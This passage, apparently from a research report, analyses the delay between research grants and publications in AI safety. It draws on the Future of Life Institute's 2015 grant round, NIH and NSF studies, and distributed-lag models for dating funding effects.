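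A conference can also reject a paper because of what its authors do as reviewers. In 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on language models, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Some preprints also appear later than they used to, because arXiv's computer science section announced in October 2025 that it would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. AI safety produces many of both, and their preprint dates may now come months after the authors finish.

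A change in ICLR's schedule could also be mistaken for growth. ICLR planned to announce its 2027 decisions on 16 December 2026, less than three months after the deadline, instead of in January as before. A count by acceptance date would then put the papers from both the 2026 and 2027 meetings in 2026, and possibly no ICLR papers in 2027 if decisions for the 2028 meeting moved back to January.

It is much less certain how much AI tools have shortened the research itself. The organisers of ICLR 2027 told experienced authors that they could "perhaps" now complete the kind of project they submitted five years ago in half the time. That is an informed guess, made while urging people to submit fewer, more ambitious papers. Projects may not get shorter even if the guess is right, because researchers can use the saved time to attempt something harder. AI tools may also reduce rejections. ICML offered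 authors feedback from a Google system before its 2026 deadline, according to a summary accompanying *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues.

If the guess is right, the effect depends on whether one counts to the preprint or to the conference. The researcher in the invented grant worked for nine and a half months before posting a preprint, so halving that time would bring the preprint forward by almost five months. Waiting and review add an average of eight and a half months before the conference, so the total would fall from 18 months to about 13, or by roughly a quarter. Hiring and the funder's assessment would take as long as before.

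A 2026 estimate can therefore still use delays measured in 2016 or 2021 for the conference part, as long as it accounts for calendar changes like ICLR's. The time spent on research needs a new estimate, and until someone measures it, a sensible range is between half the old figure and the full figure. Paper counts need the same care, because researchers who work twice as fast can double the field's output without new people or money. This has little effect on papers from 2022 and early 2023, because researchers did most of the work on them before such tools could do a large part of it.

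## Grant-to-publication delays measured from end to end

The grant-to-publication lag is the time from a grant's award or start to the publication of a paper it supported. Researchers can estimate it by adding up the separate stages, or measure it directly by taking a set of grants and checking several years later when the papers credited to them came out.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round is the best set of AI safety grants for measuring the delay from grant to publication. The last of those grants ended in 2018, and both the institute and one of its co-funders reported on the results. Studies of other sciences cover tens of thousands of grants, but much of that research needs laboratories, animals or patients.

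### The 2015 round

In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced that the institute had received almost 300 proposals and chosen 37 teams to share about $7 million over three years. The money came from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Kumar's *Grants Timeline* (2016) gives the dates.

| Step | Date | Months from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | 22 January 2015 | −5 |
| Initial proposals due | 1 March 2015 | −4 |
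| Full proposals due | 17 May 2015 | −1½ |
| Teams announced | 1 July 2015 | 0 |
| Payment and official start | 1 September 2015 | 2 |
| One-year grants end | 31 August 2016 | 14 |
| Longer grants end | 31 August 2018 | 38 |

The process took just over seven months from call to payment, which is quick for a new programme with two rounds of proposals.

The payment date may be too early for some teams. According to its *2016 Annual Report*, the Future of Life Institute spent $2.6 million that year, 84% of it on these research projects, and most of the payments were first instalments of multi-year grants. Either some teams didn't receive their first money until 2016, or the institute recorded the payments after the teams received them.

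The Future of Life Institute had to fund three-year projects through consecutive one-year grants because of how its own funding worked. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) concludes that true multi-year grants would have made it easier for grantees to plan hires and get their universities to approve them. A professor with only one year of guaranteed funding may hesitate to take on a student for five years.

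Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 contribution is a poor starting point for measuring the lag. The organization decided late in the selection process to contribute and completed the grant well after the competition ended, so some of the funded research may have begun before the grant was final.

### What the teams published

By the Future of Life Institute's count, the grantees had published 43 papers by the end of 2016, a year and a half after the announcement. The institute's *2017 Annual Report* gives 33 more for 2017. The 37 teams had therefore published 76 papers, about two each, with eight months left on the longest grants.

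These counts are approximate. The institute describes all 43 papers as peer-reviewed, but its 2016 publication list includes a working paper and a technical report. The list also includes a paper due at a 2017 conference, which the institute may have counted again the next year. Several teams have two or more papers on the list, so others may have had none.

The teams averaged 2.7 papers a month from the official start to the end of 2016, and 2.8 a month in 2017. These similar rates are surprising, because if every team had started from nothing in September 2015, there should have been very few papers at first and clearly more in the second year. The one-year grants ended in August 2016, which probably held down the total for 2017. But some of the early papers also came out too soon to have come from research that began with the grant.

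Owain Evans and two colleagues posted a preprint on learning people's preferences in December 2015, about three months after the official start of their grant. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer presented a paper on checking proofs about physical systems at a conference on 18 and 19 January 2016, four and a half months after the start. They had to write the paper and get it through review in that time. Both teams could have started work in July, when they learned they would get the money, but much of the research was probably already under way by then.

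Some of the listed papers are also only loosely connected to safety. One presents a faster method for a common statistical calculation, and another reformulates a standard classification problem. The institute explains how each might help safety, for instance by making systems easier to verify. Silva's narrow definition of AI safety would probably exclude both, so a count that uses that definition can't simply add all 76 papers.

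Despite these problems, the counts give a range for the typical lag. The institute's figures stop in 2017, so the eventual total is unknown. But the median paper appeared in 2017 if the grants produced more than 10 and no more than 76 further papers after that year. This range seems safe, since at the 2017 pace the last eight months of the grants alone would have added about 22 papers. The median paper therefore came out 18 to 30 months after the announcement, or 16 to 28 months after the official payment date.

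Excluding papers that were already under way barely changes this range. If 15 of the 43 early papers were unrelated to the new funding, the median of the rest would still fall in 2017 unless more than 61 papers appeared later.

### How much of it was new

Open Philanthropy's 2017 review looked at which projects would have gone ahead without the round. It sorted most of them into groups.

| Projects | Number | Would they have happened anyway? |
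|---|---|---|
| Particularly likely to help the field grow | 4 | No judgement given |
| Others that Open Philanthropy might have funded itself | 9 | Unlikely |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely for at least some |
| People and organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible | 8 | Somewhat likely, in a similar form |
| The Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | No judgement given |
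| Not described | 8 | No judgement given |

(The last row assumes that the groups do not overlap.)

Open Philanthropy expected that some of 14 projects, over a third of the total, would have gone ahead in some form without the grants. It named only nine as unlikely to have happened otherwise. It had low confidence in many of these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth. It had also helped to fund the round it was reviewing, and the programme officer responsible for many of the judgements had helped to run the round.

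By the time of the review, about a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that mention safety but continue work the researchers would have done anyway. Such work can be published within weeks of a grant, so a round that funds a lot of it will appear to have a short lag and a large effect when it has had hardly any effect.

Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year on average, which Open Philanthropy expected to be less than the cost of one graduate student, so most papers from such a project probably needed other money, such as a university salary or another grant.

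Open Philanthropy's contribution is hard to trace even within the round. About eight of the 37 projects were below the funding cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Without its money, the institute might have dropped those eight, or kept some of them and cut everyone's budget. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

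Some effects of the round would not appear in a list of grantees' papers. By the end of 2016, the grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops, including one at ICML that Open Philanthropy thought had helped to build the field. A researcher who first heard about AI safety there and published on it in 2018 would be part of the field's growth in response to the 2015 grants, but no record would connect the paper to them.

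### First papers and typical papers

The 2015 round is a single case with 37 teams. The NIH has data on many thousands of medical research grants, and three studies of these grants found very different lags.

*Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s* (Riley, Bibb and colleagues, 2020) covers 27,016 new grants that the NIH awarded from 2008 to 2014. The earliest paper linked to each grant in the medical database PubMed appeared an average of 15.2 months after the project started. Only 2.4% of the grants had no paper within five years.

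In *Metrics Associated With NIH Funding*, Boyack and Jordan (2011) used about 2.6 million records linking grants to articles from 1980 to 2009. They found a median grant-to-publication lag of three years for new grants.

The two results can both be right because they measure different delays. Riley and colleagues timed only the first paper from each grant, whereas we would expect a median of three years from timing all of a grant's papers. Suppose a five-year grant produces one paper at the end of each year. The first paper comes after one year and the median paper after three.

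The gap between a grant's first paper and its typical paper grows with the number of papers, since a grant with many papers has more chances of an early one. The grants in the study by Riley and colleagues averaged 17 papers each, so the first paper was a very small part of their output. A funder that reports the time to first paper will therefore make its grants seem to produce papers much faster than they do.

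*NIH Funding, Research Productivity, and Scientific Impact* (Agarwal and Tu, 2021) followed 4,451 grants for twenty years after they were first awarded in 2000. Of the papers published in that time, 44% came out within five years of the award, 71% within ten and 89% within fifteen. If papers appeared evenly between the fifth and tenth years, the median paper came out about six years after the award.

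| What the lag covers | Lag |
|---|---|
| First paper from each new grant | 15 months (mean) |
| Papers from a new grant | 3 years (median) |
| All papers under the same grant number, including renewals | About 6 years (median) |

The six-year figure overstates the delay between a single funding decision and publication, because a renewed NIH grant keeps its number. A paper from 2012 may have resulted from a renewal in 2005 or 2010 rather than the award in 2000. Treating the 2016 and 2021 grants to CHAI as one grant would inflate the delay in a similar way.

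Agarwal and Tu also found that the most productive 1% of grants had as many papers as the least productive 40%. In a field as small as AI safety was in 2015, two or three prolific groups could largely determine the average lag, so the average could be quite different in the next round even if nothing else had changed.

### Government grants in other fields

The NSF funds much more computer science than the NIH, so its grants are a better comparison. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, tracked papers from NSF and NIH grants that started in 2011, 2015 and 2020. The average number of papers per grant rose quickly, peaked two to four years after the start and then declined gradually. The pattern was very similar for all three starting years, which is some evidence that lags measured on older grants still apply to those of the early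 2020s.

Qian and colleagues could count papers from the 2011 grants over fourteen years. About half of the NSF grants had produced at least half of their papers within two years, and about 35% had done so within one. Among the NIH grants, about a third had done so within two years and about a quarter within one.

This is compatible with a peak after two to four years, because it is a share of grants rather than of papers. Suppose one small grant leads to a single paper in its first year and one large grant leads to nine papers in its third, fourth and fifth years. After two years, half of the grants have produced all of their papers, but only a tenth of the papers have come out. The typical NSF paper may therefore have taken longer than the typical small NSF grant suggests.

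Qian and colleagues count both preprints and published articles, but when a paper has both versions, they keep only the published one. In computer science, this can delay the recorded date by most of a year, so a count of preprints would probably peak earlier.

Energy research is among the slower fields. Popp (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Scientific Publications and Implications for Energy Research and Development*, compared government spending on alternative energy research with later publications and found lags of up to ten years. Lags measured from spending data can begin long before a particular researcher receives any money, as happened on a smaller scale when Good Ventures paid the NSF to fund safety projects. Energy prices and environmental policy also affect how much research gets done, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of government money. ChatGPT's release makes it similarly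 hard to isolate the effect of AI safety grants made in 2021 and 2022.

### What an acknowledgement proves

Most of these lag measurements depend on acknowledgements, the lines in which authors name the grants that supported a paper. Authors may acknowledge a grant even if it didn't pay for most of the work, the work began before the award, or the paper would have existed without it.

Riley and colleagues found that 15,983 of the 456,401 papers linked to the grants they studied (3.5%) had come out before the project started. They removed these papers because the lags would have been negative.

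The true share of papers begun before the grant must be higher. A paper published two months after a project starts passes this check, although its authors had almost certainly finished the research before the project began. Such papers stay in the data and shorten the average time to first publication. They affect the median over all papers less, since a few very early papers hardly change it.

*A snapshot of translational research funded by the National Institutes of Health*, another study of NIH awards, reports that the rate of first publication was 2% higher for each additional grant a paper acknowledged, or about 20% higher with ten grants than with one. More money may speed up research, but a laboratory with ten grants also has many projects under way at any time and can credit a new grant on a paper that was nearly finished when the money came.

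Research can also attract funding. In one NIH institute's asthma programme, the number of papers was already rising in the 1990s, before funding increased dramatically. *Toward the Assessment of Scientific and Public Health Impacts* suggests that early studies may have built the case for more support. AI safety funders also look for promising people and topics, so a rise in papers soon after a rise in grants may partly reflect what persuaded the funders to give.

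Acknowledgements can also miss papers. Agarwal and Tu note that their data exclude publications that nobody reported to the NIH. The Future of Life Institute's list instead names the grant recipient behind each paper, so it can include papers in which the grant played a minor part.

### Comparing winners with rejected applicants

To find out how many papers a grant caused, researchers need to estimate how many the grantees would have published without it. They usually compare successful applicants with unsuccessful ones whose proposals were about as good.

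*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) measured the effect of NIH grants on publications, using applications from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant led to about one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7% for standard research grants and 20% for postdoctoral fellowships.

Grantees credit far more papers than that to their grants. The NIH grants in Agarwal and Tu's study averaged 5.7 credited papers each after five years. The two studies cover different years, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about five out of six credited papers did not add to the researcher's total.

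The main explanation is that rejected applicants rarely stop working. Jacob and Lefgren argue that many find another funder. If one extra paper is a 7% increase, the typical applicant for a standard grant would have published about 14 papers in five years without it. Researchers this productive already have salaries, students and other projects.

The Marsden Fund, New Zealand's main fund for basic research, had similar results. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) compared the teams behind 1,263 second-round proposals from 2003 to 2008. Funded teams published 6% to 15% more than unfunded ones. For individual researchers, the increase was 3% to 5% a year for five years.

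Rejected applicants in the New Zealand comparison group often had money from the same fund in another year. On average, researchers took part in six proposals between 2000 and 2012 and won 1.2 grants. The difference between winners and losers is therefore smaller than the difference between having a grant and never having one.

Gush and colleagues also tried to estimate when the extra papers appeared. They found no effect in the first year after an award, an increase of about 8% in the second, no clear effect in the third, and increases of about 6% in each of the fourth and fifth. This fits a delay of at least a year, but there is no obvious reason why the effect would vanish in the third year and return in the fourth. Gush and colleagues concluded that their data were too noisy to determine the lags.

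The Swiss National Science Foundation's grants appear to have had a larger and faster effect. In *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, Heyard and Hottenrott (2020) studied 8,793 researchers involved in 20,476 applications. They paired funded researchers with unsuccessful applicants from the same field and year who had similar records and review scores. Funded researchers published about one more article in each of the three years after funding. An average researcher without a grant published 4.6 articles a year, compared with 5.6 for a similar researcher leading a funded project.

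The number of preprints was already higher in the first year, but the difference was small. Heyard and Hottenrott describe it as about one additional preprint, though they seem to have misread a logarithm. Researchers in the sample posted 0.4 preprints a year on average, and their regression shows that project leaders posted 30% more, which is closer to a tenth of a preprint a year.

The Swiss study's evidence about timing is also weakened by its counting researchers as funded in every year of a project, not just the year of the award. "One year after funding" can therefore mean one year after the third year of a grant, when a delay of two or three years would already have passed. The study also compared some unsuccessful applicants with more than 160 funded cases each, so its results depend heavily on a fairly small group.

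All of these comparisons count a researcher's total output, which can hide the effect that matters most for AI safety. Suppose a professor would publish 14 papers in five years with or without a safety grant, but the grant leads the professor to write four of them on safety. The total doesn't change, so a study like Jacob and Lefgren's would find no effect, while a count of safety papers would show an increase of four.

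Gush and colleagues think grants probably shift researchers towards the subject of the proposal, but they could not measure this. Grants could therefore move a lot of research into a field while adding little to total output. A small effect on total output is harder to reconcile with large growth from new researchers, who would add papers of their own. But these studies are mostly of established researchers, and the 20% increase for postdoctoral fellows suggests that a grant matters more early in a career.

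A grant's effect also depends on what other funding is available. A rejected NIH applicant could seek funding elsewhere for much the same research. A researcher whom the Future of Life Institute rejected in 2015 could approach plenty of other funders for ordinary machine learning research, but very few for AI safety. The Institute's grants may therefore have had a larger effect on safety papers than the NIH and Marsden results would suggest, and a similarly small effect on papers overall.

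### Which figures apply to machine learning

Much of the delay in medicine has no equivalent in machine learning. For biomedical grants, Riley and colleagues found an average of 19.2 months to the first paper for research involving people, compared with 12.0 months for animal research and 12.4 months for research with neither. Studies of people need ethics approval and volunteers, and long follow-ups take years. Most machine learning experiments need only data and computing power, which a group can rent as soon as it has money.

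Of these figures, 12.4 months is the most relevant for a first paper. It is probably still too long for machine learning, because it measures the time to an article in PubMed rather than to a preprint. A team that is already hired can reasonably be expected to release a first preprint six to twelve months after the grant starts. If a preprint appears much earlier, the work probably began before the grant.

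A typical paper takes longer, and the 2015 round is the best guide to how long because it comes from AI safety. Its range of 18 to 30 months after the announcement overlaps with the start of the NSF's peak of two to four years. Boyack and Jordan's three years is better treated as a slow case, and neither Agarwal and Tu's six years nor Popp's ten is a sensible assumption for a single AI safety grant.

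These figures are measured from different starting points. The NIH and NSF lags run from the start of the grant, so a lag measured from the funder's decision would also include the time to payment and any wait before the official start. In the 2015 round, grants started two months after they were announced.

The 2015 range also depends on who received the money. Most of the grants went to people who already had jobs, research groups and half-developed ideas. A new nonprofit that has to recruit its first researcher has no existing work to build on, and quick experiments don't shorten the time it spends hiring. For that kind of grant, the upper end of the range is a better guess than the middle, and some papers will take longer.

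There is little evidence so far that AI tools have shortened the lag. Qian and colleagues looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of grants that started in 2023 and 2024. NIH grants with more of these signs had about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but NSF grants showed no clear difference. The study measured how applicants wrote their abstracts, which may have little to do with how they did the research, and its data end in November 2025.

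## How to combine the delays and date a response

Some grants lead to papers within months and others take several years, so the papers published in any one year come from funding decisions made at different times. A single typical delay therefore isn't enough to connect a field's yearly funding with its yearly output. To work out how much each earlier period contributed, we have to add up the separate delays correctly and allow for changes in funding from year to year.

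### Adding up the stages

The mean delays of the separate stages add up to the mean delay of the whole chain, but the medians usually don't. Suppose hiring takes 3 months for 60% of grants and 9 months for the other 40%, and the research takes 6 months for 60% of grants and 15 months for the other 40%. The medians are 3 and 6 months, for a sum of 9. But if slow hiring and slow research are unrelated, only 36% of grants are fast at both stages and reach a preprint in 9 months, and the median total is 15 months. The means are 5.4 and 9.6 months, which add up to the mean total of 15. Adding up the medians that funders and programmes report can therefore give a total that is much too short.

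The delays at each stage may also be related. A new organisation, for example, might take longer both to hire and to complete its first study. If the same 40% of grants are slow at both stages, 60% take 9 months in total and 40% take 24. The mean is still 15, but the median falls to 9, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, rises from 5.3 months to 7.3. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they add up the stages of an infection. *Estimation in emerging epidemics* (Britton and Scalia Tomba, 2018) points out that the variances of two stages can be added only if the stages are independent.

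Fixed calendars are another reason the delays depend on each other. If a department admits students once a year, a payment that arrives a month late usually doesn't delay a student's start, but about one time in twelve it misses the deadline and delays the start by a year. The average delay is one month if payments arrive evenly through the year, but many don't. If one funder always pays just before the December admissions deadline assumed earlier and another always pays just after it, the average wait of fifteen and a half months is wrong for both.

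### The formula

The lag distribution of a grant is the share of its eventual output that appears in the same year, one year later, two years later and so on. With these shares, we can write the output of a whole field as

Oₜ = w₀Fₜ + w₁Fₜ₋₁ + w₂Fₜ₋₂ + … + Bₜ

or, in shorter notation, Oₜ = Σ wₖFₜ₋ₖ + Bₜ.

- Oₜ is the number of papers that come out in year t.
- Fₜ is the funding that funders approve in year t, expressed as the number of papers it will eventually produce. At an invented rate of one paper per $100,000, grants of $10 million count as 100.
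- wₖ is the share of those papers that comes out k calendar years after the decision. The shares add up to 1.
- Bₜ is the number of papers that need no new funding, for example because a company pays the researchers or a professor changes topic on an existing salary.

Illustrative weights for years 0 to 4 are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Nobody has measured such weights for AI safety, but these put the median paper two calendar years after the decision, as in the 2015 round. They peak somewhat earlier than the two to four years that Qian and colleagues found for US federal grants, which seems reasonable for a field that posts preprints.

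If funders approve money for 100 papers in 2021, 10 of them come out in 2021, 30 in 2022, 30 in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The mean lag is

(0 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.3) + (2 × 0.3) + (3 × 0.2) + (4 × 0.1) = 1.9 years.

The total for 2023 is then 10% of the papers funded that year, 30% of those funded in each of 2022 and 2021, 20% of those funded in 2020 and 10% of those funded in 2019, plus all the papers that needed no new funding.

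### How a permanent increase appears

Suppose a field has had steady funding for years and publishes 100 papers a year, all from grants. Funders double their grants in 2021 and keep them at the new level. With the illustrative weights, output rises to 110 papers in 2021, 140 in 2022, 170 in 2023, 190 in 2024 and 200 in 2025. The extra funding therefore has 10%, 40%, 70%, 90% and 100% of its full effect on annual output in those years.

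The first of these rises is easy to miss, because the number of papers can vary by ten from one year to the next for no particular reason. Someone looking for the start of the growth would probably choose 2022. Subtracting the mean lag of 1.9 years would then put the decision in 2020, a year too early.

Subtracting the delay works only from the average date of the response. In this example, the yearly increases of 10, 30, 30, 20 and 10 papers have an average date of 2022.9, and subtracting 1.9 years gives 2021. We can calculate the average date only after the response is complete, which here means waiting until the end of 2025.

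Grants to existing staff produce papers faster than this, and new PhD places produce them much more slowly. The fast and slow weights in the table are also invented, but they roughly follow the delays described earlier. In the slow profile, a student starts the year after the decision, publishes a first paper one or two years later and graduates six years after the decision.

| Share of papers by years after the decision | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean lag |
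|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: grants to existing staff | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9 years |
| Middle: the illustrative weights | 10% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1.9 years |
| Slow: new PhD places | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 4.3 years |

Two years after a permanent increase in funding, output has completed 95% of its eventual rise on the fast profile, 70% on the middle one and 10% on the slow one. The type of work funded can therefore matter more than the date of the funding decision. A funder that doubled its support for new PhD places in 2021 would see a smaller rise in output in 2023 than one that doubled its grants to existing staff that year.

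Most large funders pay for a mixture of profiles, so knowing a funder's mean lag is not enough to predict its first-year results. If existing staff write half of the eventual papers, middle-profile grants produce 30% and new PhD students write 20%, the mean lag is about 1.8 years, almost the same as for the middle profile alone. But 23% of the papers come out in the year of the decision, compared with 10% for the middle profile, and 9% come out more than four years later, compared with none.

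The formula also assumes that the weights don't depend on the amount of funding, which is doubtful when funding grows as quickly as it has recently. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. If grantees can hire only a limited number of people each year, the 2026 money will take longer to turn into papers than the 2024 money did.

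The weights also depend on when in the year grants are made. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Those grants had at most five months to produce anything in 2026, so their weight for the first year must be very small. The funder has also started making decisions faster, which shortens the time from an event to a grant but doesn't directly affect weights measured from the decision.

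### Looking forward and looking back

A researcher can measure lags by starting from a set of grants and waiting for the papers, or by starting from a set of papers and looking up the grants. In a growing field, starting from papers gives a shorter lag, because recent years had more grants.

Suppose funding, again counted in the papers it eventually produces, grows 50% a year and reaches 100 in 2023. The table uses the middle weights to show where the funded papers of 2023 come from.

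| Year of decision | Funding | Share out in 2023 | Papers in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100.0 | 10% | 10.0 |
| 2022 | 66.7 | 30% | 20.0 |
| 2021 | 44.4 | 30% | 13.3 |
| 2020 | 29.6 | 20% | 5.9 |
| 2019 | 19.8 | 10% | 2.0 |

The average paper in this group came out 1.4 years after its funding decision, although the average paper from any one year's grants takes 1.9 years. Both figures are correct, but using 1.4 years to predict when new grants will produce papers gives dates about six months too early.

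The backward weights are the forward weights wₖ, each divided by 1.5 to the power k and then rescaled to add up to 1. The difference is larger at higher growth rates. If funding doubles every year, the average lag looking back is only 1.1 years. If funding falls by a third each year, the average lag rises to 2.4 years, because most of the grants behind current papers are old. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) describes the same pattern in outbreaks, where delays traced backwards look shorter while cases are rising and longer while cases are falling.

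Health workers often trace infections backward, starting with a new patient and finding out who infected them. This gives too many short intervals during a growing outbreak, because there are many more recent cases than old ones. Using figures based on the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014–15, Britton and Scalia Tomba found that the estimated number of people each patient infects could be up to 20% too low. The two main causes were backward tracing and uncertainty about which of several contacts had infected a patient.

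Starting from the grants avoids this bias but misses papers that haven't been published yet, a problem called right-censoring. With the middle weights, a funder that checks its 2024 grants at the end of 2025 finds 40% of the eventual papers, and their mean lag is 0.75 years. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) corrects for right-censoring when estimating how long infected people took to reach hospital. People infected shortly before the data ended were included only if they were admitted quickly, and rapid growth in cases made the problem worse by increasing the share of infections that were recent.

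For grants, the simplest remedy is to wait. If that takes too long, early results are still of some use, since Qian and colleagues found that a federal grant's early output helps predict how many papers it will eventually produce.

### How economists estimate the weights

Economists often estimate the weights with a distributed-lag regression. They collect yearly totals for funding and output over many years, then find the weights that best reproduce each year's output from the funding of that year and earlier ones.

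The main difficulty is that a field's funding in one year is usually close to its funding in the next, so the regression can't easily tell their effects apart. If it estimates each weight freely, the results tend to jump around. Economists therefore often assume that the weights follow a smooth curve. In the version that Pollock, in *The Almon Lag*, sets out, the curve is a polynomial, for example

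wₖ = a + bk + ck² + dk³

so there are only four numbers to estimate, even if the lag covers ten years. Some economists also require the curve to be zero just before the year of the spending and just after the longest lag.

*Modelling and Measuring Scientific Production* (Crespi and Geuna, 2005) used this method to relate university research spending to publications in 14 rich countries, with 168 observations. When the seven weights for years 0 to 6 were estimated freely, only the year 6 weight was clearly different from zero, and the year 0 weight was negative. A smooth curve that was zero at both ends showed almost no effect in the first two years and a peak in year 5. Half of the total effect had arrived by year 4.

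The smooth curve is less convincing than it looks, because part of its shape comes from the assumptions. The effect is required to be zero just before the spending, which pulls the weight for year 0 towards zero. That may be sensible for a national university budget, but not for AI safety grants to existing staff, who can publish in the same year. Crespi and Geuna advise caution and say they were not trying to produce accurate estimates.

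Lee and Graff (2018), in *Empirical Estimation of University Knowledge Production Functions*, studied 54 departments and research units at Colorado State University from 1989 to 2012. Their unconstrained estimates of how spending affected publications were positive for spending in the current year and six years earlier, but negative for all five years in between. None of the five negative estimates was clearly different from zero, so they more likely reflect the difficulty of separating the years in the data than a real drop in publications after a department gets more money.

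The mean lag in Lee and Graff's results ranges from 2.8 to 3.6 years, depending on the assumptions. This range may be too narrow. Lee and Graff had no departmental spending figures before 2007, so they multiplied the university's total by each department's average share in later years. For 18 of the 24 years, every department's estimated spending therefore rises and falls by the same percentage, and the 54 departments provide much less independent information than 54 separately measured ones would. Lee and Graff also describe three earlier studies of firms and universities that found a long-run link between spending and output but no reliable effects for particular years.

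Adding more firms or universities doesn't necessarily help if the data for each cover only a few years. Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1984), in *Is There a Lag?*, looked at research spending and patents at 642 American manufacturers and found the sample "not particularily informative" about the lag. They had eight years of spending data for about half of the firms and ten for the others. A firm with many patents might have spent heavily before the data began, or it might simply patent more of what it invents, and they could not easily tell which. In *Patents and R&D*, their summary of the work, they tried to get around this by assuming that the influence of the unseen spending fades at a constant rate, but still found no strong evidence of a long lag.

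### Why a dozen years of AI safety data are not enough

An analysis of AI safety has an advantage over these studies, because there was so little funding before 2015 that missing data from those years hardly matters. But there are only about a dozen yearly totals, and a regression with lags of up to four years would have to estimate five weights, a starting level and a trend from them. The early totals are also so small that one productive research group could change them noticeably.

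A longer series wouldn't help much if funding had grown steadily. With 50% annual growth and the middle weights, the number of funded papers published each year is 51% of the number that year's funding will eventually produce. The series would be identical if every paper came out in the year of the decision, with no lag instead of a mean lag of 1.9 years, but the same money produced only 51 papers instead of 100. Only independent evidence of how many papers a dollar buys could distinguish the two cases.

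The result holds for any set of weights. Valaška and Boďová (2026) prove in *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* that when something grows exponentially at a constant rate, delays in observing it change the level of the series but not its growth rate. If AI safety papers and AI safety funding grew at similar rates, we therefore could not infer anything from that about how long grants take to produce papers.

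Two series that both rise over time will seem related even if neither affects the other. The number of AI safety papers would probably correlate well with almost anything that grew over the same decade, including the number of AI papers on other subjects. Crespi and Geuna included a time trend in their regression for this reason. A trend removes much of the false correlation, but it also removes much of the information in a short series.

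The remaining way to estimate the weights is to see when output responded to a sudden change in funding, such as a doubling or halving. The collapse of FTX caused one of the sharpest changes in AI safety funding, but it came in the same month as ChatGPT's release. A regression on yearly totals therefore could not separate any fall in papers caused by FTX's collapse from any rise caused by ChatGPT.

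An event study, which compares output in each year before and after an event, would not be an independent check on a distributed-lag regression. Schmidheiny and Siegloch show in *On event studies and distributed-lags in two-way fixed effects models* that the two methods give the same numbers if the event study treats the effect as constant beyond the first and last years it covers. For AI safety it is therefore better to take the weights from individual grants tracked for several years, and to use more than one profile.

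### From papers back to decisions

Output alone isn't enough to run the formula in reverse and work out when the funding decisions were made, because very different histories lead to the same output. For example, the field in the table published 100 papers a year until 2020 and reached 200 in 2025, and all three explanations reproduce that output to within rounding.

| Year | Papers | Funding if the middle weights apply | Funding if the fast weights apply | Funding if redirected researchers wrote all the extra papers |
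|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2021 | 110 | 200 | 125 | 100 |
| 2022 | 140 | 200 | 175 | 100 |
| 2023 | 170 | 200 | 191 | 100 |
| 2024 | 190 | 200 | 203 | 100 |
| 2025 | 200 | 200 | 204 | 100 |

Three explanations fit the paper counts equally well. Funders may have doubled their grants in 2021, increased them gradually over three or four years, or done nothing new while the number of papers that needed no new funding rose from 0 to 100. Grant records would help distinguish between these explanations, because they imply quite different amounts of funding in 2021.

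The slow weights also fit the output if we assume unusual swings in funding. Funders would have to raise their grants to double the original level in 2019 and triple it in 2020, then cut them by half in 2021. We can reject this history as implausible, but the output alone doesn't rule it out.

Small errors in the paper count cause even bigger problems. With the middle weights, only 10% of a year's funding affects output in the same year, so five extra papers in 2021 raise the inferred funding for 2021 by 50. That extra funding should have produced 15 more papers in 2022. Because the 2022 count doesn't include them, the calculation lowers the funding for 2022 by 150, and then raises the funding for 2023 by 300. By the third year, the five-paper error has produced a funding error larger than the field's whole budget.

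Considering only smooth histories can prevent these swings, but it also rules out a sudden decision, which may be what analysts are trying to date. It is safer to work forward from the recorded grants, applying the fast, middle and slow weights to them and checking whether the actual output falls within the resulting range.

Even a good fit would be weak evidence for a particular history. Valaška and Boďová simulated one virus variant replacing another, with a different reporting delay for each. When the variants' growth rates changed over time, the replacement often followed a nearly perfect logistic (S-shaped) curve, but the growth advantage calculated from it was substantially wrong.

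The same problem can affect safety's share of all AI papers. If safety papers typically appear two years after the decision to do the work and other AI papers after one, the 2023 share reflects safety decisions from 2021 and other decisions from 2022. This difference in delay doesn't change how fast the share grows while both fields grow at constant rates, but it does if either suddenly speeds up.

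### When funding follows growth

The formula assumes that funding leads to papers, but funders also choose fields because they are growing. *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017) compared grant funding across thousands of research topics. Of the 136 most prominent topics, 133 had received funding, compared with 3.7% of the topics in a low-prominence group. Funding per researcher was also far higher in the prominent topics, so having more researchers does not fully explain the difference.

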